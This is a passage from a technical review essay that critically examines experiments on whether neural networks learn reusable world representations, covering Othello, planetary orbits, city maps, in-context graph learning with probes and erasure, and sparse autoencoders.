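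This objection doesn't apply to R-IB, since two inputs with the same board should get the same answer however strange the labels are. More data didn't improve R-IB either. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB on Othello fell from 0.86 to 0.58, while its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. The extra examples seem to have taught it about particular lists of moves.

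The last column of the table comes from a more ordinary transfer test. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to predict which colour had more discs, whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, and whether Black had more along the edges. Pretraining improved accuracy on all three questions for all five networks. The transformer rose from 85.5% to 96.5% on the top-or-bottom question, and from an already high 96.7% to 99.6% on the edge question. Something these networks learn from predicting moves therefore helps them estimate who is winning, but the test can't show whether it is the internal board that probes recover.

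Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores also transferred better. As evidence, they combine the scores into one ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and report the sizes of its correlations with performance on the three new tasks, but not their signs. Recomputing the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes for accuracy, about 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but all three are negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on the new tasks. The RNN with random starting weights strongly affects these correlations, because its D-IB is so close to 1 that its ratio is about 23. R-IB alone correlates positively (0.53) with accuracy on the task of predicting which colour has more discs. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to transfer, and the transfer results deserve more weight than the paper gives them.

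### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If the networks do not extrapolate from the board, they may extrapolate from something coarser that was enough for their original task, such as the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share. Vafa and colleagues split D-IB into one score for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and another for pairs whose legal moves differ. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, and Mamba scored 0.49 and 0.73. The other networks followed the same pattern, so all of them were worse at distinguishing boards that allow the same moves.

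Fine-tuning networks to output the whole board gave a similar result. Even when the predicted board contained mistakes, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, which could explain part of the gap. For example, on the line with five positions, the middle three allow the same steps and are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs of positions that allow different steps are on average 2.3 steps apart. A network that merely confused nearby positions would show the same gap. Comparing equally similar boards with and without the same legal moves would have separated these explanations.

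The result is compatible with the accurate Othello probes, because a network's activations can distinguish boards that have the same legal moves even if the network relies less on those distinctions when it learns a new task from a few examples.

### Planetary orbits

Kepler predicted planetary orbits by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and applied to much else. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits well has also learned something like Newton's law.

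Vafa et al. (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems and turned each planet's coordinates into tokens by dividing each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next token, and its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small datasets whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). Unlike an oracle that predicts from the Newtonian state, the fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

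They also fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. An oracle given the same labels predicted well by using the two labelled points with the most similar states.

The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then looked for the law behind its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). It found the correct law every time from the oracle's predictions.

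Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if each galaxy had a different law. But the galaxies were random samples from one test set, so there was no reason for the law to change between them. More likely, the predictions follow no simple formula and the search fitted their errors differently each time. That would still be a failure, but it would not mean the network contains five laws of gravitation.

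The comparison with the oracle was also somewhat unfair, because the oracle received the masses. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its own mass, so the network could hardly infer that mass from the positions. Yet the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which varied by a factor of up to 10,000 between planets. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two labelled points from every test system, so it could in principle learn the right scale, but it had to store a separate one for each system. This is less of a problem in the result for our own solar system, because they rescaled the forces on each planet to a maximum of one. In another experiment, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but the fitted formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

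### The elicitation objection

A network may have a capability that a test fails to bring out. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found ways to bring out a model's latent capabilities long after its release. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) argues that anyone who claims a model lacks a robust world model must either examine its internals or explain why the behavioural test fully elicits what the model can do.

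Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the missing values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but did not say that the values were forces. Within one system, the force is a constant divided by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, so one labelled value is enough to find the constant. Most predictions were poor. All three models could surely state Newton's law if asked, so failing to apply a law in this test does not mean that a model lacks it.

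The objection has less force against the networks trained on orbits, because fine-tuning can change every weight and is already a strong way to elicit a capability. In the experiment on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, trained for 10,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data. In the experiment with thousands of systems, they tested the network on the states most similar to those in its training data, so its failure there is hard to blame on too little effort to elicit the capability.

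The Othello test was much less thorough. It used a fixed fine-tuning recipe and few examples. The same networks did well at predicting which colour had more discs. Increasing the number of fine-tuning steps from 50 to 500 barely changed the transformer's scores, which rules out too little training as the explanation. But a different method, such as training only a new readout at the layer where the board is easiest to decode, might have produced a higher R-IB.

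The objection also does not address part of the claim, because an inductive bias is what a learner does by default with limited data. A network that needs a special method to bring out its internal board does not use that board by default, even if the board is there. The special method matters to someone who wants to know what the network could ever do, but the default matters more if they plan to fine-tune it in the usual way.

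### Whether the orbit network had a usable map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa and colleagues released. The network divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each represented by a vector. These vectors began as random and unrelated, so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. A linear probe on the trained embedding table recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86, and in the recovered map a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such a poor map cannot compute distances, let alone gravitational force.

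This supports the idea that the network lacked the knowledge rather than merely failing to show it. But the probes covered only the embedding table. Because the network predicts positions very accurately, later layers must process the coordinates more precisely than the probe results suggest.

The number of bins had a large effect on the map. In experiments with simpler waves, the probe's error followed

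1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for a map of the same quality. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving new networks the coordinates as continuous numbers. They also added noise to past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with their own small errors. With these changes, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

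The new networks still represented forces imprecisely unless Liu and colleagues limited how far back they could look:

| Positions the network can see | Linear probe for force, R² | Linear probe for the shape of the ellipse, R² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better over long periods, so someone choosing between them on predictive accuracy alone would not have picked the Newtonian one, which encodes the force.

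It is less surprising than it looks that the network with two positions represents the force. For a planet of unit mass and a short time step Δt, the force is approximately

F ≈ (rₜ₊₁ − 2rₜ + rₜ₋₁)/Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position. This is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. A network that predicts the next position from the last two comes close to having the force as its training target. The sun's mass was also the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and the Keplerian network had all the information it needed to compute it. The probes show which quantities each network makes linearly available. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian kind to generalise further, but they did not fine-tune either network on a new task.

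### Adding cities to a learned map

Vafa and colleagues tested networks on new tasks in the same world. Park instead added new cities to the world and tested whether his network could perform familiar tasks with them. He used small six-layer transformers that had learned seven tasks about real cities: distance, the area of a triangle, angle, compass direction, perimeter, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments cross.

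He first compared networks trained on different tasks. For each network, he computed the inner products between the activation vectors of all pairs of cities, after subtracting the average vector, and collected them in a matrix. The similarity of two networks with matrices K and L is

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is 1 if the two arrangements of cities are the same except for rotation and scale. Between networks trained on one task each, it was as low as 0.48, even leaving out the crossing task, which no network could learn alone. With two or three tasks each, the average rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks that had no task in common. This supports the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, though only for one architecture in a world of two coordinates. Networks trained only on distances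 were the least similar to the rest.

To add the 100 invented cities, Park took the network that had learned all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100,000 examples of one task that involved the new cities. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original data and a few examples of every task, using only the old cities. These last examples were included to keep the network able to perform the other tasks, so they partly answer the elicitation objection.

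He scored each task from 0, for no improvement on the new cities, to 1, for doing as well on them as on ordinary cities. For errors, the scale is logarithmic, so if the error on ordinary cities is 10, reducing the error on the new cities from 1,000 to 100 scores 0.5. By this score, the new cities carried over to the other tasks when the network learned them through angles, but not when it learned them through distances.

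Combining tasks made the difference clearer. Park fine-tuned on all 21 pairs of tasks, and pairs that included distance tended to do worse on the remaining tasks than the better of the two tasks alone. The problem persisted in a network with about four times as many parameters.

Missing information cannot explain the failure. Distances to three known cities that are not in a line are enough to fix a position, and the network had at least 1,000 examples per new city on average. The invented cities' location in the ocean was not the problem either, because the network placed them correctly on its internal map when Park included them from the start of training.

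The activations partly explain this result. Park fitted linear probes to 4,000 real cities and used them to locate the invented ones. When fine-tuning had included distances, the errors were almost ten times as large as when it had not. The network seems to have stored the new cities in a form that worked for the distance task but did not match its existing map of real cities. The probes had no penalty on large weights, however, so some of the error could come from small shifts along directions in which the activations for real cities hardly vary. This problem does not affect the evidence from the network's poor answers on other tasks, which does not depend on the probes.

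Park describes this as a difference between using a network and updating it. All seven tasks may use one map when the network answers a question, yet gradient descent on one task can still store new facts outside that map. This could leave a representation fractured, in Kumar and colleagues' sense, without a probe on the original cities detecting it. Tasks whose networks were dissimilar when trained alone also tended to share new cities poorly, but Park stresses that this is only a correlation.

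### Naming a hidden city

Large language models have passed a very similar-looking test. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, on facts about five places with names such as "City 50337". The facts gave distances and compass directions between each place and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but no training example revealed this.

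When asked which city a code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. A model that had learned the five city names but not which code matched each city would get 20%. The fine-tuned models were also asked to choose a local food from a list whose other options came from neighbouring countries. They assigned the right answer a probability of 57%, although nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned food.

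This is clear evidence of reuse, because the models inferred a hidden fact from questions about distance and direction, then combined it with knowledge from their original training to answer a different kind of question. But the evidence is only behavioural. Treutlein and colleagues had no access to GPT-3.5's activations, so they could not check whether the models used an internal map like the one probes recover from Llama-2.

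The task was also easier than Park's. The hidden places were famous cities that the model had already learned a great deal about, so it only had to link each code to an existing representation, and a rough location was enough to find the right one. (The average error on distances to faraway cities was 283 kilometres.) Park's cities were new points in the ocean, and his network had to build a representation of each. Compass directions may also have helped, since angle and compass was one of the task pairs that worked well for Park. The two studies therefore don't disagree about whether distances alone are enough.

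Treutlein and colleagues found the same ability in other tasks, but it was unreliable. After training on input–output pairs for functions with meaningless names, GPT-3.5 could often write the definition of a simple function such as x + 14, and could sometimes find the input for a given output. It did worse on more complex functions. When a question required applying one learned function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, although its training had included such combinations for other functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. OpenAI did not disclose how the models differed, so the cause could be size or something else.

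The task was also difficult without fine-tuning. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities.

### Training on the state before reinforcement learning

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the quality of the world representation, which none of the preceding experiments did. It used a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, which has about 3.67 million states and can be solved from any of them in at most 11 moves. An eight-layer transformer received the colours of a scrambled cube's 24 squares and learned to output a shortest solution. The data never showed the cube's state after a move.

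One group of networks trained only on solutions. A second group first learned to predict the colours of all 24 squares after random moves, then trained on solutions. A third learned both at once. Linear probes recovered the cube's state more accurately from the second and third groups. Gupta and colleagues also used the probes to replace the internal state with that of another cube at the same distance from being solved. The second and third groups were more likely to respond with a good move for the replacement cube, so they seem to have relied more on this internal state.

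All three groups then trained further with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries several solutions and receives a reward only for those that work. The groups that had learned to predict the state gained more from this, especially on cubes that needed many moves. The second group did best, but its extra stage of training could account for some of its advantage. The third group is the better comparison because it trained on the same cubes as the first, with an additional loss.

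This shows that a better representation of the state can make later training more effective. But Gupta and colleagues trained the network to represent the state, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network forms a reusable representation without being trained to. The later training was also on the same task, solving cubes. They describe the study as work in progress, limited to one architecture and one puzzle.

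### Why some transfers work

Neither the amount of new data nor performance on the original task explains why some networks succeeded and others failed. The orbit network had thousands of labelled systems and still predicted forces badly, and Park's network had plenty of distances. Almost all of these networks were excellent at their original task.

A more promising explanation is that the tasks differ in how much the network has to learn during fine-tuning. A network that already tracks the discs only has to add them up to determine which colour has more. To answer a question about the food in City 50337, GPT-3.5 has to connect a new name to a city it already represents. Computing gravitational force requires a distance, a nonlinear function of that distance, and masses that the original task may hardly have needed. Random labels for boards have no simple relation to anything the network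 represents.

This fits the preference for simple solutions that Zhang, Chen and Chen assumed in their theorem. That preference explains Park's result less well, because angles and distances are both simple functions of position, but only the angle task put the new cities on the shared map. The path gradient descent takes also seems to matter, independently of simplicity, and no one has yet shown how to predict it from the task.

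The successful cases also leave open whether the network uses its old representation for the new task, which editing could test. Someone could fine-tune an Othello network to output which colour has more discs, then flip discs on its internal board using probe directions found before fine-tuning. If the answer changed whenever the majority changed on the edited board, the network would be using its old representation. If the answer stayed the same, the benefit of pretraining probably came from something else.

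## In-context experiments: whether a language model can use structure it has just inferred

Fine-tuning stores new structure in a network's weights. In in-context learning, a language model learns structure from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to do this with the hidden cities. Other in-context experiments use simpler invented worlds and models with accessible activations, so researchers can check whether a model has inferred the structure before testing whether it can use it.

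### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed ordinary words at random on a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. (Park also ran the experiments with invented cities.) For example, suppose the graph is this grid, with links between horizontal and vertical neighbours:

| apple | bird | car | lamp |
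|---|---|---|---|
| river | milk | plane | chair |
| box | sand | sun | mango |
| glove | salt | code | train |

A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour, as in "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun". The prompt contains only the walk, without mentioning a grid. In the graph-tracing task, the model has to continue the walk, so after "sun" the valid words are "plane", "sand", "mango" and "code". The score is the total probability the model assigns to valid words.

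Park and colleagues averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each word over its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along the two directions in which the averages varied most. As the walk grew longer, the points moved into the shape of the grid, and the same happened with a ring. In the ring experiment, the points for "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching the words' positions on the ring.

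When the prompt arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the calendar order still dominated the plot, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions. Even so, the model learned to predict neighbours on the new ring. A structure from the prompt can therefore be present in the activations, and the model can do well on the task, even when another structure is more prominent.

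### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well activations match a graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar activations. Take four words on a line, apple–car–bird–water, with one activation each:

| Activations, in that order | Energy | Energy as a share of the total | Distance correlation |
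|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the top row, each of the three links has a squared difference of 1, and the sum counts each link twice. The bottom row has the lowest energy, although its activations contain no information about the line. Lepori and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words, linked or not. That sum is 40 in the first two rows. If the activations were unrelated to the line, the ratio would be about 0.5 here, because three of the six pairs are linked. They also report the distance correlation, which compares distances between activations with the number of steps between words on the graph.

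Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, and concluded that the reorganised activations allow the model to do the task. The timing is suggestive, but a longer prompt could easily produce both effects in that order without one causing the other. In a preliminary test, editing activations along the plotted directions also affected the model's accuracy.

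### Copying as an alternative explanation

Every step in the walk is a valid step, so a model could do the task by remembering which words followed which. Park and colleagues considered this. If n words are equally likely, the chance that a given word has appeared in the first l words is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which matched neither this curve nor one that required a word to appear twice. But both curves assume that copying works perfectly once a word has appeared often enough. A mechanism that gradually becomes more reliable with repetition could produce a different curve.

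*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 blog post by Arditi, proposes such a mechanism. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from one position to another. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. Induction heads then use that information to find what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the two kinds of head together make the model more likely to predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears.

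Arditi tested this by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a 4-by-4 grid was about 0.90 without any change:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

The grid could be a by-product of the previous-token heads. They mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. A word's average vector over many occurrences therefore contains a little of each neighbour's vector. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, a plot of the vectors showed a clear grid.

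The result with induction heads shows that a grid in the activations is not enough for good performance. The model may still use the grid, though, because switching off previous-token heads damaged both the grid and the accuracy. Arditi also notes that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only after many words, so simple mixing can't be the whole explanation.

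Some in-context learning goes beyond copying pairs. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), each point on a hidden grid could produce several words, and the experimenters withheld certain pairs of words from neighbouring points. When those pairs later appeared, the model scored them above pairs from points that were not neighbours, so it must have inferred something about the points behind the words. However, the task was still to predict the next word in a walk on the grid.

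### Answering after a delay

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the inferred structure for anything else. They studied Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and an OLMo-2 model with 13 billion. The graphs were square grids and lines, each with 16 or 25 words. For lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. The activations generally came to match the graph, although in some cases the match later worsened.

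Their first test changed only the format of the prompt. In the prefilled condition, the walk began the model's reply, so the model could continue it. In the instruction condition, the walk was in the user's message, and several formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The models reliably predicted a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the other.

The activations matched the graph about equally well in both conditions, and if anything slightly better in the instruction condition. Lepori and colleagues had also chosen prompt lengths at which the match was especially good, and longer prompts did not help. The activations therefore contained the same information, but the models could not use it a few tokens later. Copying would explain this, because a model can directly look up what followed the current word only if the current token is a word from the walk, and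 in the instruction condition it is a formatting token.

### Adaptive world modeling

The second test, adaptive world modeling, required the models to apply a new rule. The prompt showed the walk, then examples of one word mapped to another, then a word whose partner the model had to supply, but it did not state the rule. Under a two-step rule on the grid above, "apple" goes to "box" and "bird" to "sand", so "car" should go to "sun". One-step rules work the same way but always lead to a neighbour.

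All four models did poorly. Their best results included about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both rules, which is not far above what guessing can achieve. Under a one-step rule, the answer is always next to the query, so a model can guess any word that appeared beside the query in the walk. This succeeds 33.3% of the time on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% on the 5-by-5 grid. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a next word, of which the first has one neighbour and the other 14 have two, so guessing succeeds (1 + 14 × 0.5)/15 = 53.3% of the time.

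Lepori and colleagues give no such baseline for two-step rules, but one can be calculated for the 4-by-4 grid. The rule divides the grid's 16 words into eight pairs. The prompt shows six pairs, and the query is a word from a seventh, which leaves three unused words. A model that guesses among those three has a one-in-three chance of being right without knowing anything about the grid. An accuracy of 40% is therefore only slightly above guessing for both rules.

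### Separating encoding from use

A model could fail this test because it never inferred the grid, because it could not work out the rule from the examples, or because it could not apply the rule to the grid. The activation measurements are evidence that the models did infer the grid. To test whether they could work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt and left the rest of the task unchanged. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid for one-step and two-step rules.

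They also measured the activations for the words in the examples and found higher Dirichlet energy than for the same words in the walk, so the model had not fully carried the grid over to the examples, where it was needed. Putting three completed versions of the task in the prompt, with the same words in the same places, did not help much either, which suggests that the problem was not just the models failing to connect the examples to the walk.

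Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations were largely inert, meaning decodable but not used in this context. The evidence supports this, with the reservation that the coordinates in the activations may be less precise than the stated ones, which are exact. A map could match the grid well on average but be too imprecise to pick out the word exactly two steps away. A fairer comparison would give the model stated coordinates with errors as large as those in the activations.

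They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt stated the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, which passed the lenient grading even if they put the words in the wrong places.

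The models were more accurate, though still not perfect, when told the grid's size and that the examples mapped one position to another. Restricting their written reasoning generally hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro, but removing it sometimes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably. Nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' activations, so it is unclear whether the models use an internal map or work out the links in writing.

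### Demonstrations from different worlds

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, by Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), shows that the result depends on what else is in the prompt. They put up to 32 solved versions of the two-step task before the question. Each version had its own walk, examples and answer, with the words in different places, so a model could not copy an earlier answer. They tested nine models on five kinds of graph, with walks of 48 to 80 words.

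The models received 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, then levelled off. GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 demonstrations, although it was prompted to answer without any explanation. Demonstrations helped even when they came from different kinds of graph. They helped much less if they lacked the walks or the examples, or if the examples followed no consistent rule.

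Some of this improvement comes from elimination. Demonstrations can teach a model that the answer is a word missing from the examples, which leaves three candidates on the 4-by-4 grid. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words in the final walk, which removes the information about the grid. The 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, while three closed models, including GPT-6.1-Terra, did clearly worse. Among answers that were one of the three remaining candidates, the share of correct ones also rose with demonstrations and exceeded the one in three expected from guessing.

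The closed models are therefore the best evidence that demonstrations help a model use an inferred grid. But Matsutani and colleagues could examine activations only in open models, and their main analysis covers the Qwen3 models, in which most of the improvement seems to come from elimination.

### The same map in a different place

To find the grid in the activations, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe that converts each word's activation vector h into two coordinates, z = Wᵀh. The probe estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

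p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²),

where β is a constant fitted with W and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random pair of neighbours above a random pair of non-neighbours, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the averages over five runs for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the 4-by-4 grid:

| Layer | Probe score, no demonstrations | Probe score, 16 demonstrations | Fitted on none, tested on 16 | Overlap between the two probes' planes |
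|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.19 |

The demonstrations changed where the model represented the grid but did not make it easier to decode. Each probe reads a plane within the model's 2,560-dimensional activations, and the overlap between two planes is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. By the last layer, the overlap between the planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations was only 0.19. Noise in fitting the probes is unlikely to explain this, because the overlap between the planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations was 0.88. The words' positions relative to one another hardly changed, so the model seems to have stored roughly the same map along different directions.

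Matsutani and colleagues describe the representation as shifting in directions nearly orthogonal to its original subspace. The average shift across all words is nearly orthogonal, but that doesn't show that the map itself moved. Adding the same vector to every word's activations leaves the differences between words unchanged, and the probe uses only those differences. In 2,560 dimensions, almost any vector is also nearly orthogonal to a given plane. The researchers acknowledge that the angle alone is not enough. The low overlap and the poorer performance of probes transferred between settings are better evidence that the map moved.

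At the last layer, a probe fitted on prompts without demonstrations lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing when applied to prompts with 16 demonstrations. A newly fitted probe could decode the grid almost as well as before, so relying on the first probe alone could have led someone to conclude wrongly that demonstrations weakened the representation. A model can also fail to use a representation in some prompts but use it in others. Lepori and colleagues found that the representation was largely inert in the prompts they tested, but their results don't show that the models could never use it.

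### Erasing the map

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the activations for the final walk. If h̄ is the average vector over all the words and Π projects onto the probe's plane, the edit is

h ← h − Π(h − h̄).

This moves all the words to the same point on the plane and leaves everything else unchanged. They made the edit at every layer, then fitted a new probe and erased its plane too, repeating this for 20 rounds, as in amnesic probing. For comparison, they did the same with random planes perpendicular to the probe's, scaling each edit to move the activations as far as the original edits did.

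The table gives the resulting fall in the log probability of the correct answer on the 4-by-4 grid. A fall of 0.1 means the probability dropped by roughly 10%.

| Model | No demonstrations, map / random plane erased | 16 demonstrations, map / random plane erased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.117 / 0.221 | 0.106 / 0.052 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.129 / 0.124 | 0.050 / 0.023 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.023 / 0.102 | 0.026 / 0.039 |

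Relative to erasing a random plane, erasing the map did more damage with demonstrations than without them in all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the change was statistically significant in 12. But much of the change came from erasing a random plane, which became less harmful in all 15 combinations. Erasing the map became more harmful in only eight.

The random edits are a slightly odd control because activations usually vary little along a random plane. Matching the size of the edit means magnifying that small variation, which may produce activations that no real prompt would. That could explain why, without demonstrations, erasing a random plane usually did more harm than erasing the map. The erasure was also incomplete. At layer 20 of the smallest model, a new probe still scored about 0.7 after 20 rounds, so the model may still have used what was left.

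Other measurements fit the idea that demonstrations help a model connect the examples with the walk. With more demonstrations, the Dirichlet energy of the words in the examples fell, meaning that their activations matched the grid better. Lepori and colleagues had found a poor match in this part of the prompt. When producing the answer, the model also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the examples.

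### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Matsutani and colleagues also tried demonstrations from different worlds on more practical tasks. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. In Mind2Web, it chooses the next action on a website. They also gave general language models a list of Othello moves, without naming the game, and asked for a legal next move. Demonstrations improved accuracy on all of these tasks, even though the demonstrations involved different puzzle rules, websites or boards from the final question.

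These results are harder to interpret than those for the grid. The small models in the study rarely solved a whole ARC-AGI puzzle, so the score was the share of correct cells. Copying the input grid gets 51% of cells right on the first version of ARC-AGI and 57% on the second. In Othello, a random square is a legal move 16% of the time, and a random empty square 41%. Demonstrations could therefore raise the Othello score considerably just by teaching a model not to play on a square already in the list. The study's analysis of activations covers only the graph task, so it gives no evidence that an internal board or a representation of the website caused the improvement.

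### What would show that a model uses the map

Neither study shows that moving the map makes it usable. Demonstrations also show the model what kind of answer to give and change how it processes the examples. Either effect could raise accuracy while the map moved for some other reason. A direct test would be to leave out the demonstrations, move the map to the plane it occupies when they are present, and see whether accuracy improves.

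The studies also don't show that a model finds the answer by moving across the map. Lepori and colleagues did not edit activations, and Matsutani and colleagues only erased parts of them. Swapping the positions of "sun" and "mango" on the internal map would be more informative, because a model that uses the map to go two steps down from "car" should then answer "mango". The best model to test would do much better with the real walk than with a shuffled one, but so far the clearest examples are closed models.

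## Whether the reusable features are few

If a network has few reusable features, researchers are more likely to find them and to be able to change one without disturbing the rest. "Few" could mean that few features are active at once, that each variable takes up few dimensions, or that few variables depend directly on one another.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as parts of both cats and cars. The superposition hypothesis explains this as a way for a network to represent more features than it has neurons. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) write that features that rarely occur together can share a neuron and be distinguished by the pattern of activity across several neurons.

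A layer with two neurons can have three features whose directions are 120° apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). When only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 2, the activations are (2, 0). But strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give the same activations, because the three directions add up to zero. The two activations therefore cannot determine the three strengths without a further assumption.

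A sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes that few features are active. It computes a list of strengths s from the activation vector a, with no strength below zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of dictionary directions dᵢ. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to lower

‖a − Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ,

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength. Both solutions above rebuild (2, 0) perfectly, but their total strengths are 2 and 5, so the penalty favours the first. It also has a side effect. The lowest loss comes at a strength of 2 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the SAE reports 1.9. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths.

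The objective can also favour a feature that the network does not have. If features 1 and 2 often occur together, each with a strength of 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). A dictionary with an extra direction pointing that way can rebuild them with a total strength of 1 instead of 2, so the sparsest description merges the two features into one.

### Probing with a few neurons or features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested sparsity without an SAE by limiting linear probes to k neurons. They probed for more than 100 features in seven language models. Some contextual features each seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers, while early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons.

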